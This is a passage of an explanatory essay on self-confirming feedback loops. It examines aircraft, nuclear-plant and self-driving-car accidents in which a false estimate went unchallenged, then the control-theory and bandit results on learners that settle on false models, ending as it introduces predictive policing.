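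Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. AVweb's *Lion Air*, which summarises the Indonesian investigators' final report, gives the sensor's calibration error as 21 degrees. The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight, a day earlier. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off immediately. MCAS began to push the nose down once the pilot retracted the flaps.

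Pushing the nose down could not clear the false condition, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the true angle is 4 degrees, the sensor reads 21 degrees too high, and the system intervenes above 12. The sensor then reads 25. Lowering the nose reduces the reading, but to bring it down to 12 the true angle would have to be −9, and by then the wings would be forcing the aircraft downwards. Unlike the faulty thermostat, which settled with the room chilly, MCAS could settle only at an attitude in which the aircraft could not stay in the air.

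All three conditions hold. The false angle drove the trim, MCAS used the same sensor to decide whether to trim again, and the other sensor's reading did not affect that decision. Unlike the thermostat's false reading, which came to look correct, this one kept indicating the same danger, so MCAS kept applying the same remedy. The error in the estimate could stay constant while each activation put the aircraft in more danger.

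Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) records that the angle-of-attack value became wrong shortly after take-off and that the left stick shaker stayed on until near the end of the flight. The US transport safety agency, the NTSB, concluded that the sensor's vane, the part that turns with the airflow, had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. If so, the reading no longer followed the airflow, and nose-down trim could not have brought it back to normal.

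According to The Independent, the pilots could not trim by hand because the aircraft was flying too fast, so they switched the stabiliser's electric power back on, and MCAS forced the nose down again. Cutting the power had stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, but MCAS was still using the same wrong estimate when the power returned.

### Two frozen sensors against one that worked

An obvious remedy is to add sensors and compare their readings. Airbus airliners have three angle-of-attack sensors, and the computers discard one if its readings differ from those of the other two. This works if the sensors fail one at a time.

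On an Airbus A321 registered D-AIDP, two angle-of-attack sensors stuck at the same wrong value. *Airbus AoA angle of attack sensor issue*, an article by the security company Pen Test Partners, explains that the voting algorithm then discarded the only valid reading. The stall protection lowered the nose, and the aircraft began a descent that nobody had commanded. The pilots had enough height to deal with it. Of the aircraft cases, this one fits the definition best, because the computers had the correct reading and rejected it. The vote worked like the gate in a Kalman filter, except that it rejected a reading for disagreeing with two other sensors rather than with a prediction.

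The same kind of failure contributed to the loss of XL Airways Germany flight 888T on 27 November 2008. The Airbus A320 was on a flight to check its systems before it returned to its owner, Air New Zealand. According to the investigators' account in *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft three days earlier without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into the sensors and froze during the cruise, and two of the three stuck at identical values. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) adds in its *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* that they stayed in those positions until the end of the flight.

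The crew wanted to check that the automatic protection would prevent a stall. At about 4,000 feet, they reduced thrust, let the aircraft slow down and waited for the protection to act. It could not act because the blocked sensors had disabled it. The pilots were checking the protection against the speeds marked on the display as the points where it should start, but those marks were also wrong because they depended on the same frozen sensors.

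So far the case meets all three conditions, although the wrong estimate led to a failure to act. The stall warning then sounded at an angle close to the theoretical stall angle, which David and Sartorius take as a sign that the third sensor was working. That sensor's reading had no effect on the protection, but it did reach the warning, and the captain responded by adding thrust and lowering the nose.

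The loop was therefore broken before the crash, which had a different mechanism. While the aircraft slowed down, the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully towards nose-up. The flight controls then switched to a mode without automatic trim, and the captain did not correct the stabiliser by hand. As thrust and speed increased, the nose rose past 50 degrees and he lost control. The low altitude and the improvised test left little room to recover, and all seven people on board died. As with Hitomi, the false reading put the craft in a dangerous position and a separate problem destroyed it.

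### Air France 447: a warning that stopped when the stall got worse

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. An Airbus A330 calculates its airspeed from air pressure, using three forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. Ice crystals can block the probes for a minute or two and make the measured speed drop sharply. In one example in the BEA's report, the indicated speed falls from 272 knots to 97.

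The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three measured speeds. They drop one that differs too much from the others, and if the remaining two also disagree, they reject both and switch to a mode with fewer protections. They also switch if the chosen speed suddenly falls by more than 30 knots. This second test is useful when ice blocks several probes at once, because the probes could then give the same wrong speed.

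On Air France flight 447, the speed shown on the left display fell from about 275 to 60 knots. The autopilot disconnected, the controls changed mode, and the pilots had to fly by hand. Unlike in the 737 MAX, the automation detected that its speed estimate was unreliable and stopped acting on it, so the accident does not meet the first condition for a self-confirming loop.

The stall warning provides the better argument for calling the accident self-confirming. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. This rule prevents false alarms, because a vane needs enough airflow to point in the right direction. But in a very deep stall, the measured speed can drop below 60 knots while the aircraft is still falling fast.

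| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; the pilot pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:51 | Stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| about 2:11:42 | Measured speeds become invalid; the warning stops after 54 seconds |
| 2:12:02 | The pilot says he has no more displays |
| about 15 seconds later | He pushes the nose down; the speeds become valid and the warning returns |
| 2:14:28 | Recording ends |

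When the warning stopped, the angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was losing about 10,000 feet a minute. Pushing the nose down was the right response, but it raised the measured speed above the limit and set the warning off again. Because the pilot's actions affected the warning, a pilot who judged those actions by it would have concluded that lowering the nose caused a stall and that raising it was safe.

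It is unclear whether the pilots reasoned like this. The warning fell silent more than a minute and a half after the first nose-up input, so the silence can't explain how the stall began. The pilots had also not recovered during 54 seconds of continuous warning. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the investigation, the crew either thought the warnings were false or mistook the shaking of the aircraft for a sign of flying too fast. The silence may have prolonged the stall, but the evidence does not show that it caused the accident. Flying's *The Final Chapter* notes that the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

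### Three Mile Island: a lamp wired to the command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, a lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The plant's owners had installed the lamp after the valve stuck open a year earlier, the Commission found, so it was supposed to help with this fault.

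Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the valve has stuck after the command to close. The lamp gives the same indication whether the valve is shut or stuck, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance is still 10% after the operator checks the lamp. The lamp could reveal a missing command, but not a valve that had failed to respond to one.

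The leak lasted about two hours and 22 minutes, until operators closed another valve further along the pipe. BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability* lists signs during the leak that contradicted the lamp: a hot drain pipe, rising radiation, water collecting in a sump and falling pressure in the reactor. None of these depended on the command signal, so a sceptical operator could have worked out that the valve was open. The lamp alone therefore did not make the error self-confirming.

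A second, less famous indication fits the definition better. The operators judged how much water was in the reactor from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Their training had stressed that they must not let this tank fill completely, so when the level rose, they reduced the emergency flow of water into the reactor. But the system now contained a mixture of steam and water, so a high level in the tank did not mean that the reactor had enough water.

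The gauge may have measured the level correctly. The mistake was in the sensor model, the inference that a full tank meant the reactor was covered. The operators acted on that belief by cutting the water supply, and they judged the result by the same level reading that had misled them. They did not put the other signs together. All three conditions hold, but the estimator in this loop was a group of people. The Commission concluded that the operators' mistakes turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident, and it blamed poor training as well as the equipment.

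### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian without a past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found no report of a sensor or system failure in the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to work out where she was going.

The software predicted each object's path from its class and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. A car in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. Calculating a speed requires at least two positions, so after nearly every change the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. At the last change, 1.2 seconds before the impact,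 it classified her as a bicycle, assigned her a goal despite the missing history, and placed her in the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
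| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Even when the software had a history of her movement, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because it was designed to treat vehicles and bicycles there as following the traffic. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

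The delay used up the distance in which the car could have stopped. The software capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Based on the speeds the NTSB lists, the car was about 48 metres from the point of collision 2.5 seconds before impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. At 1.2 seconds, it had 22 metres left and needed at least 27. The software then held back braking for one second, a pause Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

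The Uber case meets the definition for about four seconds. A wrong prediction kept the car on course, and the software used that same prediction to judge its plan safe. It also repeatedly discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, which would have shown her crossing. But the car's driving did not help keep the estimate wrong, and the software kept using current readings, which exposed the error as soon as they placed her in the car's lane. HAKUTO-R's software, by contrast, blocked its rangefinder for the rest of the flight.

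After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for people crossing between crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history mattered, because the new software also classified her correctly.

### Cruise in San Francisco: the wrong kind of collision

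On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her as well and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath because its software had classed the collision as a side impact, as Cruise acknowledged in a statement. Moving out of traffic can be sensible after a side impact, but not when someone is under the car.

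Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash. The woman had fallen out of view of the lidar, the laser sensor the car used to detect objects, but a camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs until the car stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. It also had the wrong position for the car, which was already in the lane next to the kerb, so even under its own rules there was little reason to move.

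The first and third conditions clearly hold, because the car acted on a false account of the collision and the camera images that contradicted it had no effect. The second is doubtful. The missing pedestrian made the way ahead look clear, which is a kind of false check, but the software made only one wrong classification and one short manoeuvre, so there was hardly time for a loop. This was mainly a perception error followed by a harmful default response.

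### What an accident report can establish

The order of events matters when diagnosing self-confirmation, and investigators can often reconstruct it very precisely. Only the recording from flight 447 shows that the stall warning stopped after the nose-up inputs had begun. Without Uber's logs, the crash would look like a simple failure to see somebody in the dark.

The flight recorder on the A330 did not store the speed shown on the right-hand display, and the pilot at the controls was sitting on the right. So investigators can't be sure what speed he saw during part of the flight.

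The frequency of such loops is much harder to estimate. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but those trips were not really comparable, since the software kept changing and few trips would have met a pedestrian in that place at night. Even if they had been comparable and exactly one had ended this way, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from one in 9,000 trips to one in two million. Nobody investigated the trips on which the software lost track of somebody and no harm resulted. Accident reports are written only when harm occurs, so a collection of them will make any mechanism look more dangerous than it usually is.

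The reports also rarely isolate one cause. Indonesian investigators listed 89 findings on the Lion Air crash and named no single cause, as Bellamy (2019) reports. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), and both French and American investigators criticised it. The NTSB said the report omitted its evidence about the bird. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* notes that the Ethiopian report does not discuss the crew's actions either. Both sides accept that a false reading triggered MCAS, so the dispute does not change that part of the account, but it does affect how much of the outcome should be attributed to the loop.

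Some investigators also have a stake in the result. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response to the San Francisco crash, and the firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024). The review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors' own. This is a better reason to doubt the review's account of the companies' conduct than to doubt Exponent's technical findings, which are unfavorable to the car.

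### When people rely on the same indication

A person can break a self-confirming loop only by using evidence that the loop does not control. At Three Mile Island, such evidence was available in the control room, but the operators trusted the lamp and the level gauge. The XL Airways crew watched speed marks that were based on readings from the frozen sensors. In both cases, having more people involved provided no independent check until somebody looked at other evidence.

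Uber relied on a human operator to notice what its software missed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash. Her inattention was a separate failure, but the design made it worse because the car gave no alert when the software first recognised the emergency. The alarm sounded a second later, 0.2 seconds before the impact, so a distracted operator's only prompt to look up depended on the same late estimate.

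Distrusting instruments is not enough to prevent accidents. The pilots of flight 447 may have dismissed a correct stall warning because they had just seen their speed readings fail. The 737 MAX crews also faced a confusing mix of alarms, some of them false, and Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots that MCAS existed. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing, following official guidance, had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

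The day before that crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely. The Anchorage Daily News reports that an off-duty Lion Air pilot was riding in the cockpit and that his help seems to have been crucial. The crew switched off the electric trim, so MCAS could no longer move it. They did not report the trim problem after landing, and the next crew took off without knowing about it.

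## When does a system that learns from its own actions settle on a false model?

In the cases so far, a sensor gave false readings, or software discarded or misread correct ones. A system that learns from experience can go wrong even if every reading is accurate and the software uses them all. It has to learn how the world responds to its actions, but it sees responses only to the actions it takes. A false model can therefore survive if it leads the system to choose an action whose result the model predicts correctly.

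### Acting as if the estimate were exact

A shop that doesn't know how strongly price affects its sales could estimate the effect from past sales and charge the price that would be best if the estimate were right. It would then add the new sales to its records and repeat. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, describe it as doing estimation and optimisation in isolation. The shop ignores the uncertainty in its estimate when it sets a price, and it never sets a price to improve the estimate.

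Certainty equivalence means treating the best estimate of a system's state as exact. It gives the best possible controller when the system is linear, its costs are quadratic, its noise is Gaussian and the designer knows the model. The controller's actions don't affect the accuracy of the estimate in this case, so it has no reason to experiment. It can have a reason when the model contains unknown parameters, because its actions then determine how much it can learn about them from the data.

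### What a closed loop hides

Take a system with a single state variable x, such as a ship's distance from its intended course:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

Here u is the correction the controller applies and w is a random disturbance with variance 1. The number a is the share of a deviation that would remain after one step without any correction, and b is the strength of the correction. A simple controller makes the correction proportional to the deviation, u = −k·x, where k is the gain. Substituting this into the equation gives

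x(t+1) = (a − b·k)·x(t) + w(t)

The data now depend on a and b only through the combination a − b·k. Suppose a and b are both truly 1 and the gain k is 0.5. Apart from the disturbances, the deviation halves at every step. It would also halve if a were 0.8 and b were 0.6, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. More data would make the estimate of a − b·k more precise but could never distinguish the two models.

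These models' predictions differ by 0.2x + 0.4u, which is zero only when u = −0.5x. The controller follows this rule, and any other rule would expose the difference. With a gain of 0.7, for example, the true system would keep 30% of a deviation, while the false model predicts 38%. Lecture slides by Pelckmans (2010) show that using two different gains is enough to determine both numbers, as is adding an outside signal to the loop.

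Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström found that standard estimation methods give correct answers for a number of systems under feedback, and that the most informative input may even require some feedback. Problems arise when the feedback rule never changes and nothing else disturbs the input. A certainty-equivalent controller tends towards this condition by itself, because its gain stops changing as its estimates settle.

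### When false parameters give the right controller

Some controllers work well despite this problem. In minimum-variance control, the only goal is to keep x as close to zero as possible, however large the corrections. The best gain is a/b, which cancels the whole deviation in one step. A learner with false values of a and b would use their ratio as its gain and predict complete cancellation. If the data match this prediction, the deviation has vanished, so the gain must be right.

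For example, a learner that believes both numbers are 0.5 would choose a gain of 1, which is also the best gain for the true system. The data would rule out the false pair of 0.8 and 0.6 here, because that pair leads to a gain of 1.33, which overshoots by a third of the deviation at every step.

Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, proved a much more general result of this kind. Their regulator estimates a model by least squares, which gives biased estimates when the noise at one step is related to the noise at the next. Yet they showed, in a result they called "somewhat surprising", that if the estimates converge, the controller is the minimum-variance one an engineer would have calculated from the true parameters.

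*Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström, 1975) gives an example of a regulator that settles on a wrong model but still controls the system optimally. Its model ignores the relation between successive noise terms and may assume the wrong strength for the correction. The one parameter it estimates settles at a wrong value, but this bias offsets the model's errors and gives the right gain. The estimate stops changing only when successive outputs are uncorrelated, and in this system the best gain is the only stable one that makes them so. In a simulation, performance was very close to the optimum after 50 steps. By 1975, engineers had used such regulators on a paper machine and an ore crusher, and one had worked as a supertanker's autopilot for more than a year.

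This luck ends when the controller must also limit its corrections, for example to save fuel or reduce wear. Campi and Kumar (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Control of an LQG System*, explain that false parameters can then persist and produce a strictly worse controller. The table shows this for the one-variable system, where the cost at each step is x² + u². Each false model correctly predicts what will happen under the gain computed from it.

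| Model | a | b | Recommended gain | Share of deviation left after a step | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.618 |
| False, mild | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.667 |
| False, severe | 0.817 | 0.087 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.889 |

The learner performs only 3% worse than the best controller when its mistake is mild, but 79% worse when it is severe. In the severe case, the learner greatly underestimates the strength of its corrections, so it makes small ones, and their small effects match its predictions.

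In this one-variable system, every surviving false pair leads to a wrong gain, because the right gain and the observed behaviour would together determine both numbers. According to *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018), good control of a system with many variables is enough to reveal the true parameters only if the matrix that plays the role of a has full rank. In one variable, this means that a isn't zero.

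### Borkar and Varaiya's theorem

The same thing happens outside linear systems. In *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) studied systems that jump between states with probabilities that depend on the action and on an unknown parameter. The learner has a finite list of possible parameter values and a control rule for each. At every step, it picks the value that makes its past observations most likely and applies the matching rule.

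They proved that the estimate converges to some value α*, and that the system behaves just as the learner expects under the rule for α*. Under that rule, the transition probabilities for α* are the same as those for the true value, α₀. They may differ for every action the rule doesn't choose, so α* need not equal α₀. Borkar and Varaiya (1982), in *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains*, extended the analysis to continuous ranges of parameters and to cases where the learner's range does not include the true value.

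According to *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mandl proved in 1974 that the estimates converge to the truth if the candidate models satisfy an identifiability condition. Any two models must predict different behaviour for every action in every state, so that any action can help tell them apart. This requirement is very strong, and even a choice between two slot machines violates it, because playing one machine gives no information about the other.

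The theorem also implies that a false model the learner settles on never underestimates the lowest achievable cost. Once the learner has settled, its model correctly predicts the cost of its own controller, and that cost can't be lower than the cost of the best controller for the true system. The two false models in the table have costs of 1.667 and 2.889, against a true optimum of 1.618. An overoptimistic model would lead the learner to an action with worse results than predicted, which would refute the model. A pessimistic model can survive because it can discourage the learner from ever trying the action that would refute it.

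### An estimate that cuts off its own evidence

The theorem allows a learner to settle on a false value but doesn't show how often this happens. Keskin and Zeevi simulated a simple case in which the response to an action x is θ·x plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The true θ is 2.5. The learner estimates θ by least squares and then chooses x to be its estimate minus 1, so the correct action is 1.5.

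If the estimate equals 1, the learner chooses x = 0. The response is then pure noise whatever θ is, so the estimate stays at 1 forever. Keskin and Zeevi call this an uninformative fixed point. They ran the simulation 2,000 times. After 10,000 steps the estimate had settled at 1 in 20% of the runs, and in those runs it was still close to 1 after 30,000.

An estimate can get stuck near 1 without reaching it exactly, because information about θ builds up in proportion to x². To estimate θ to within about 0.1, a learner that chooses x = 1.5 needs 400 readings. A learner whose estimate is 1.01 chooses x = 0.01 and would need nine million. As the estimate approaches 1, the actions become less informative, so the estimate becomes less likely to move away.

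Keskin and Zeevi proved that this model has only two possible outcomes. The estimate converges to the truth if the sum of all the x² values grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if the sum stays finite. The second outcome has a positive probability whenever the uninformative value is false. If the range of allowed estimates excludes the uninformative value, the estimate always converges to the truth.

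Keskin and Zeevi recount that Anderson and Taylor conjectured in 1976, based on simulations, that repeated least squares would find the right answer in a similar problem. Lai and Robbins published a counterexample in 1982.

A changing world often doesn't dislodge a stuck learner, because a learner at x = 0 can't detect changes in θ, however large they are. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ rise and fall steadily between 2.5 and 4.5, the estimate still settled at 1 for 20% of runs. When θ followed a random walk, which could bring it back near 1 repeatedly, the share rose to about 45%. Only a θ that kept moving away from 1 helped much, and the estimate then followed it in over 96% of runs.

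### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the clearest answer to when a learner settles on a false model. It studies a learner that repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. The learner is greedy in the certainty-equivalent sense. After each reward, it finds the model that best fits all the rewards so far by least squares, and chooses the arm with the highest mean reward in that model.

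Their main theorem assumes that the learner has a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one. It also assumes that each model gives every arm a mean reward between 0 and 1 and has a single best arm, and that the noise is normally distributed with variance 1. Finally, it assumes that the learner starts with some warm-up data from trials it did not choose.

A decoy is a false model on the list whose best arm is not the truly best one, but which gives the correct mean reward for that arm. If f* is the true model with best arm a*, and f′ is the decoy with best arm a′, then

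f′(a′) = f*(a′) < f*(a*)

A problem is self-identifiable if, for every inferior arm, the list of models and the arm's exact mean reward are enough to show that the arm is inferior. This is the same as having no decoy.

By the theorem, greedy learning succeeds if and only if there is no decoy. Success means that, whatever the warm-up data, the total loss compared with always choosing the best arm grows no faster than the logarithm of time, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each arm, it has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's arm in every later round, so its expected loss grows in proportion to time.

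For example, suppose the true mean reward is 0.5 for arm A and 0.8 for arm B. The learner's list contains the true model and one rival, in which the means are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. The rival is a decoy because it ranks A above B and its mean for A is correct.

Only trials of B can distinguish the two models. The learner adopts the rival if the average reward from B is below 0.55, halfway between 0.3 and 0.8. After one trial of B, the probability of this is about 40%. The learner then chooses A forever and loses 0.3 per round. Rewards from A average 0.5, as the rival model predicts, so the learner has no reason to reconsider.

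A learner whose first trial of B goes well keeps choosing B, but if a run of low rewards pulls B's average below 0.55, the learner switches to A and never returns. Including these later switches, the probability of ending on the wrong arm is about 69%. More warm-up trials of B reduce the risk of abandoning it, both at the start and later.

| Warm-up trials of B | Chance of choosing A at the start | Chance of ever getting stuck on A |
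|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 69% |
| 4 | 31% | 54% |
| 16 | 16% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

A small change in the rival model would remove the trap. If that model gave A a mean reward of 0.6 instead of 0.5, a learner stuck on A would see rewards averaging 0.5, below the predicted 0.6. After enough trials, the true model would fit the rewards better and the learner would switch to B.

### Why the theorem is true

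The proof that a learner succeeds without decoys follows the same reasoning. Suppose the learner has chosen an inferior arm many times. The average reward from that arm is then very close to its true mean, so any model with a different mean for the arm fits worse than the true model, and the learner won't adopt it. Since there are no decoys, the arm is also inferior in any model that has its mean right, so the learner chooses another. The learner therefore chooses each inferior arm only a limited number of times.

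Slivkins and colleagues show that a decoy can trap the learner when two unlucky events coincide. The warm-up rewards from all the other arms fall close to the decoy's false predictions, and the average reward from the decoy's arm stays close to that arm's true mean in every later round. If both occur, the decoy always fits best. Each event has a positive probability, and the two are independent because they concern different arms, so they can occur together with positive probability.

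This guaranteed probability can be extremely small when there are many arms or the models differ only slightly. The theorem therefore shows where permanent failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Slivkins and colleagues note that greedy learning has had mixed results in large experiments, performing well in some settings. Their assumption that the list contains the true model is also generous, since real learners often have only approximations.

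Slivkins and colleagues found decoys for almost all versions of several standard problems, including those where the reward is a linear function of the arm's features. Suppose an arm consists of two switches, each set to +1 or −1, and the reward is 0.6 times the first setting plus 0.2 times the second. Setting both to +1 earns 0.8. A false model with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 prefers +1 and −1, and predicts a reward of 0.4, which is what that setting earns. The learner can therefore settle on the false model even though it considers only linear rules.

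They also show that greedy learning's success is weak evidence of its merit, because any algorithm succeeds in a problem without decoys if it stops choosing arms that its data have shown to be inferior.

### Players in a game

Economists have studied the same trap among people. In the early 1990s, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player in a game chooses the best strategy given their beliefs, and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs must be right about what happens, but may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently. For example, a company may stay out of a market because it expects the existing seller to start a price war. If the seller would have tolerated a competitor, the company will never find out. In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, the players' expectations about each other's strategies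 are correct.

Staying ignorant can also be a sensible choice. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) analysed a decision-maker who considers the value of information but values later rewards less than earlier ones. They showed that for some problems the best strategy never leads to complete learning, because finding the truth would sacrifice more reward than it would bring. Settling on a false model is therefore not always a design error, but it is one if the designer never compared the reward lost by learning the truth with the reward lost by not knowing it.

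### What it costs to find out

The most direct remedy is to try the neglected action on purpose. Robbins proposed this forced exploration in 1952, using experiments at fixed times. A common modern version chooses an action at random in a small share of rounds. If the learner in the example with arms A and B did this in 1% of rounds, it would try B about once every 200 rounds while stuck on A. It would need about five trials of B on average to recover, and would lose roughly 300 units of reward before it did.

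A hundred deliberate trials of B at the start would work better. They would lose 20 units of reward if the rival model were true and B were really worse, while a learner stuck on A loses that much in 67 rounds. But this comparison is valid only if a bad trial loses a little reward. If B is an untested setting on an aircraft, one trial could cause a crash, and no later benefit would make up for it.

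Control engineers often prefer dither, a small random signal added to every correction. In the one-variable system, if the learner has settled on the mild false model, adding +v or −v at random makes the two models' predictions differ by 0.4v. To tell the models apart with a 2.3% chance of error, the learner needs about 100/v² steps, which is 100 steps if v is 1 and 10,000 if v is 0.1.

The dither adds about 2.67v² to the cost of each step, so the whole experiment adds about 267 whatever the dither's strength. The better controller would need about 5,500 steps to save that much. With the severe false model, the experiment adds only about 75, which the better controller saves in roughly 60 steps. Detecting a large mistake therefore adds little to the total cost in this system, although the learner can't know in advance whether its mistake is large or small.

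Where large movements are dangerous, weak dither is safer, but it takes longer to work, and the system keeps using the false model in the meantime. Dither also works poorly on some systems. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), a survey, reports that if the inputs affect parts of the state only indirectly, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

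In principle, a controller could value each action for both its immediate result and what the controller would learn from it. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this dual control around 1960. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem exploration versus exploitation, as *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) points out. The calculation has to cover every possible future observation and how each could change the controller's estimates. Åström wrote in 1975 that the approach had given useful insight, but that it required "exorbitant calculations" and his group had not yet implemented it.

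A narrower calculation is feasible. In *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control*, Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues (2026) fit two rival models to the data, compute the input for which their predictions differ most, apply it and repeat. They used this method in the laboratory to choose between models of light-sensitive proteins in cells, with the brightness of a light as the input. The calculation penalizes extreme inputs, but it still searches for conditions in which at least one model must be wrong. Testing under such conditions is much easier to accept for cells in a laboratory than for a vehicle with passengers.

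Another remedy is to favor optimistic models, because the false models that survive are pessimistic. Campi and Kumar add a small bonus to the fitting procedure for models that predict good performance. The bonus must grow without limit, so that it eventually rules out pessimistic models, but more slowly than the logarithm of time, so that it doesn't outweigh the data. They proved that the resulting controller achieves the best possible long-run performance. However, their proof allows for rare moments when the controller makes the system unstable. A single one could destroy a real machine, even though these moments have no effect on an average over infinite time.

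*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to programs that learn a simulator of their environment and train inside it. On a standard set of Atari games, optimism raised the average score of one leading program, DreamerV3, from 97% to 153% of the human level. It made no difference in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known to be hard to explore. Failing in a video game does no harm, so these scores don't show whether optimism is safe elsewhere.

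A learner can also escape by discarding old data. Keskin and Zeevi proved that a certainty-equivalent learner avoids their uninformative fixed point, without deliberate experiments, if it bases its estimates on a suitably chosen number of recent observations. In their example, a learner with only ten recent readings at x = 0.1 would have a standard error of about 9.5 in its estimate of θ. Its next estimate would probably be far from 1, and it would then take a large and informative action. That action is an unplanned experiment whose size depends on the noise. On a dangerous system, a planned experiment within known limits would usually be better.

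Sometimes the task itself supplies enough variety. Kumar and Praly (1987) proved that a controller following a changing target finds the true parameters if the target varies in enough different ways. Slivkins and colleagues found a similar result for learners that see new information before each choice, such as the features of the products on offer. There are no decoys if the reward is a linear function of these features and each option's features vary independently in every direction. Even slight variation is enough, but learning is slower when there is less of it.

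This kind of learning needs no deliberate experiments, but it depends on circumstances that the designer may not control. Slivkins and colleagues show that a decoy can remain if one option has a feature that no other option has. A learner that wrongly rates this feature as harmful will never choose that option, and its experience with the others can't correct the mistake. Police and medical records can have the same gap, since they mostly cover the places and patients that somebody decided to check.

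## What happens when a system's decisions determine which data it collects?

A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. If it approves the loan but charges a high interest rate because it doubts the borrower will repay, it sees the outcome, but the high rate may itself cause a default. The lender's decisions therefore determine which outcomes it sees and can also change them, and it uses the resulting records to make later decisions.

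The two effects need different remedies. A lender that knows how it chose its borrowers can often adjust its records for that selection, but the adjustment will not show what a borrower would have done at a lower rate.

### Two districts and an urn

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can send patrols there. The crimes that officers discover on patrol then enter the records used to make the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this loop with an urn model.

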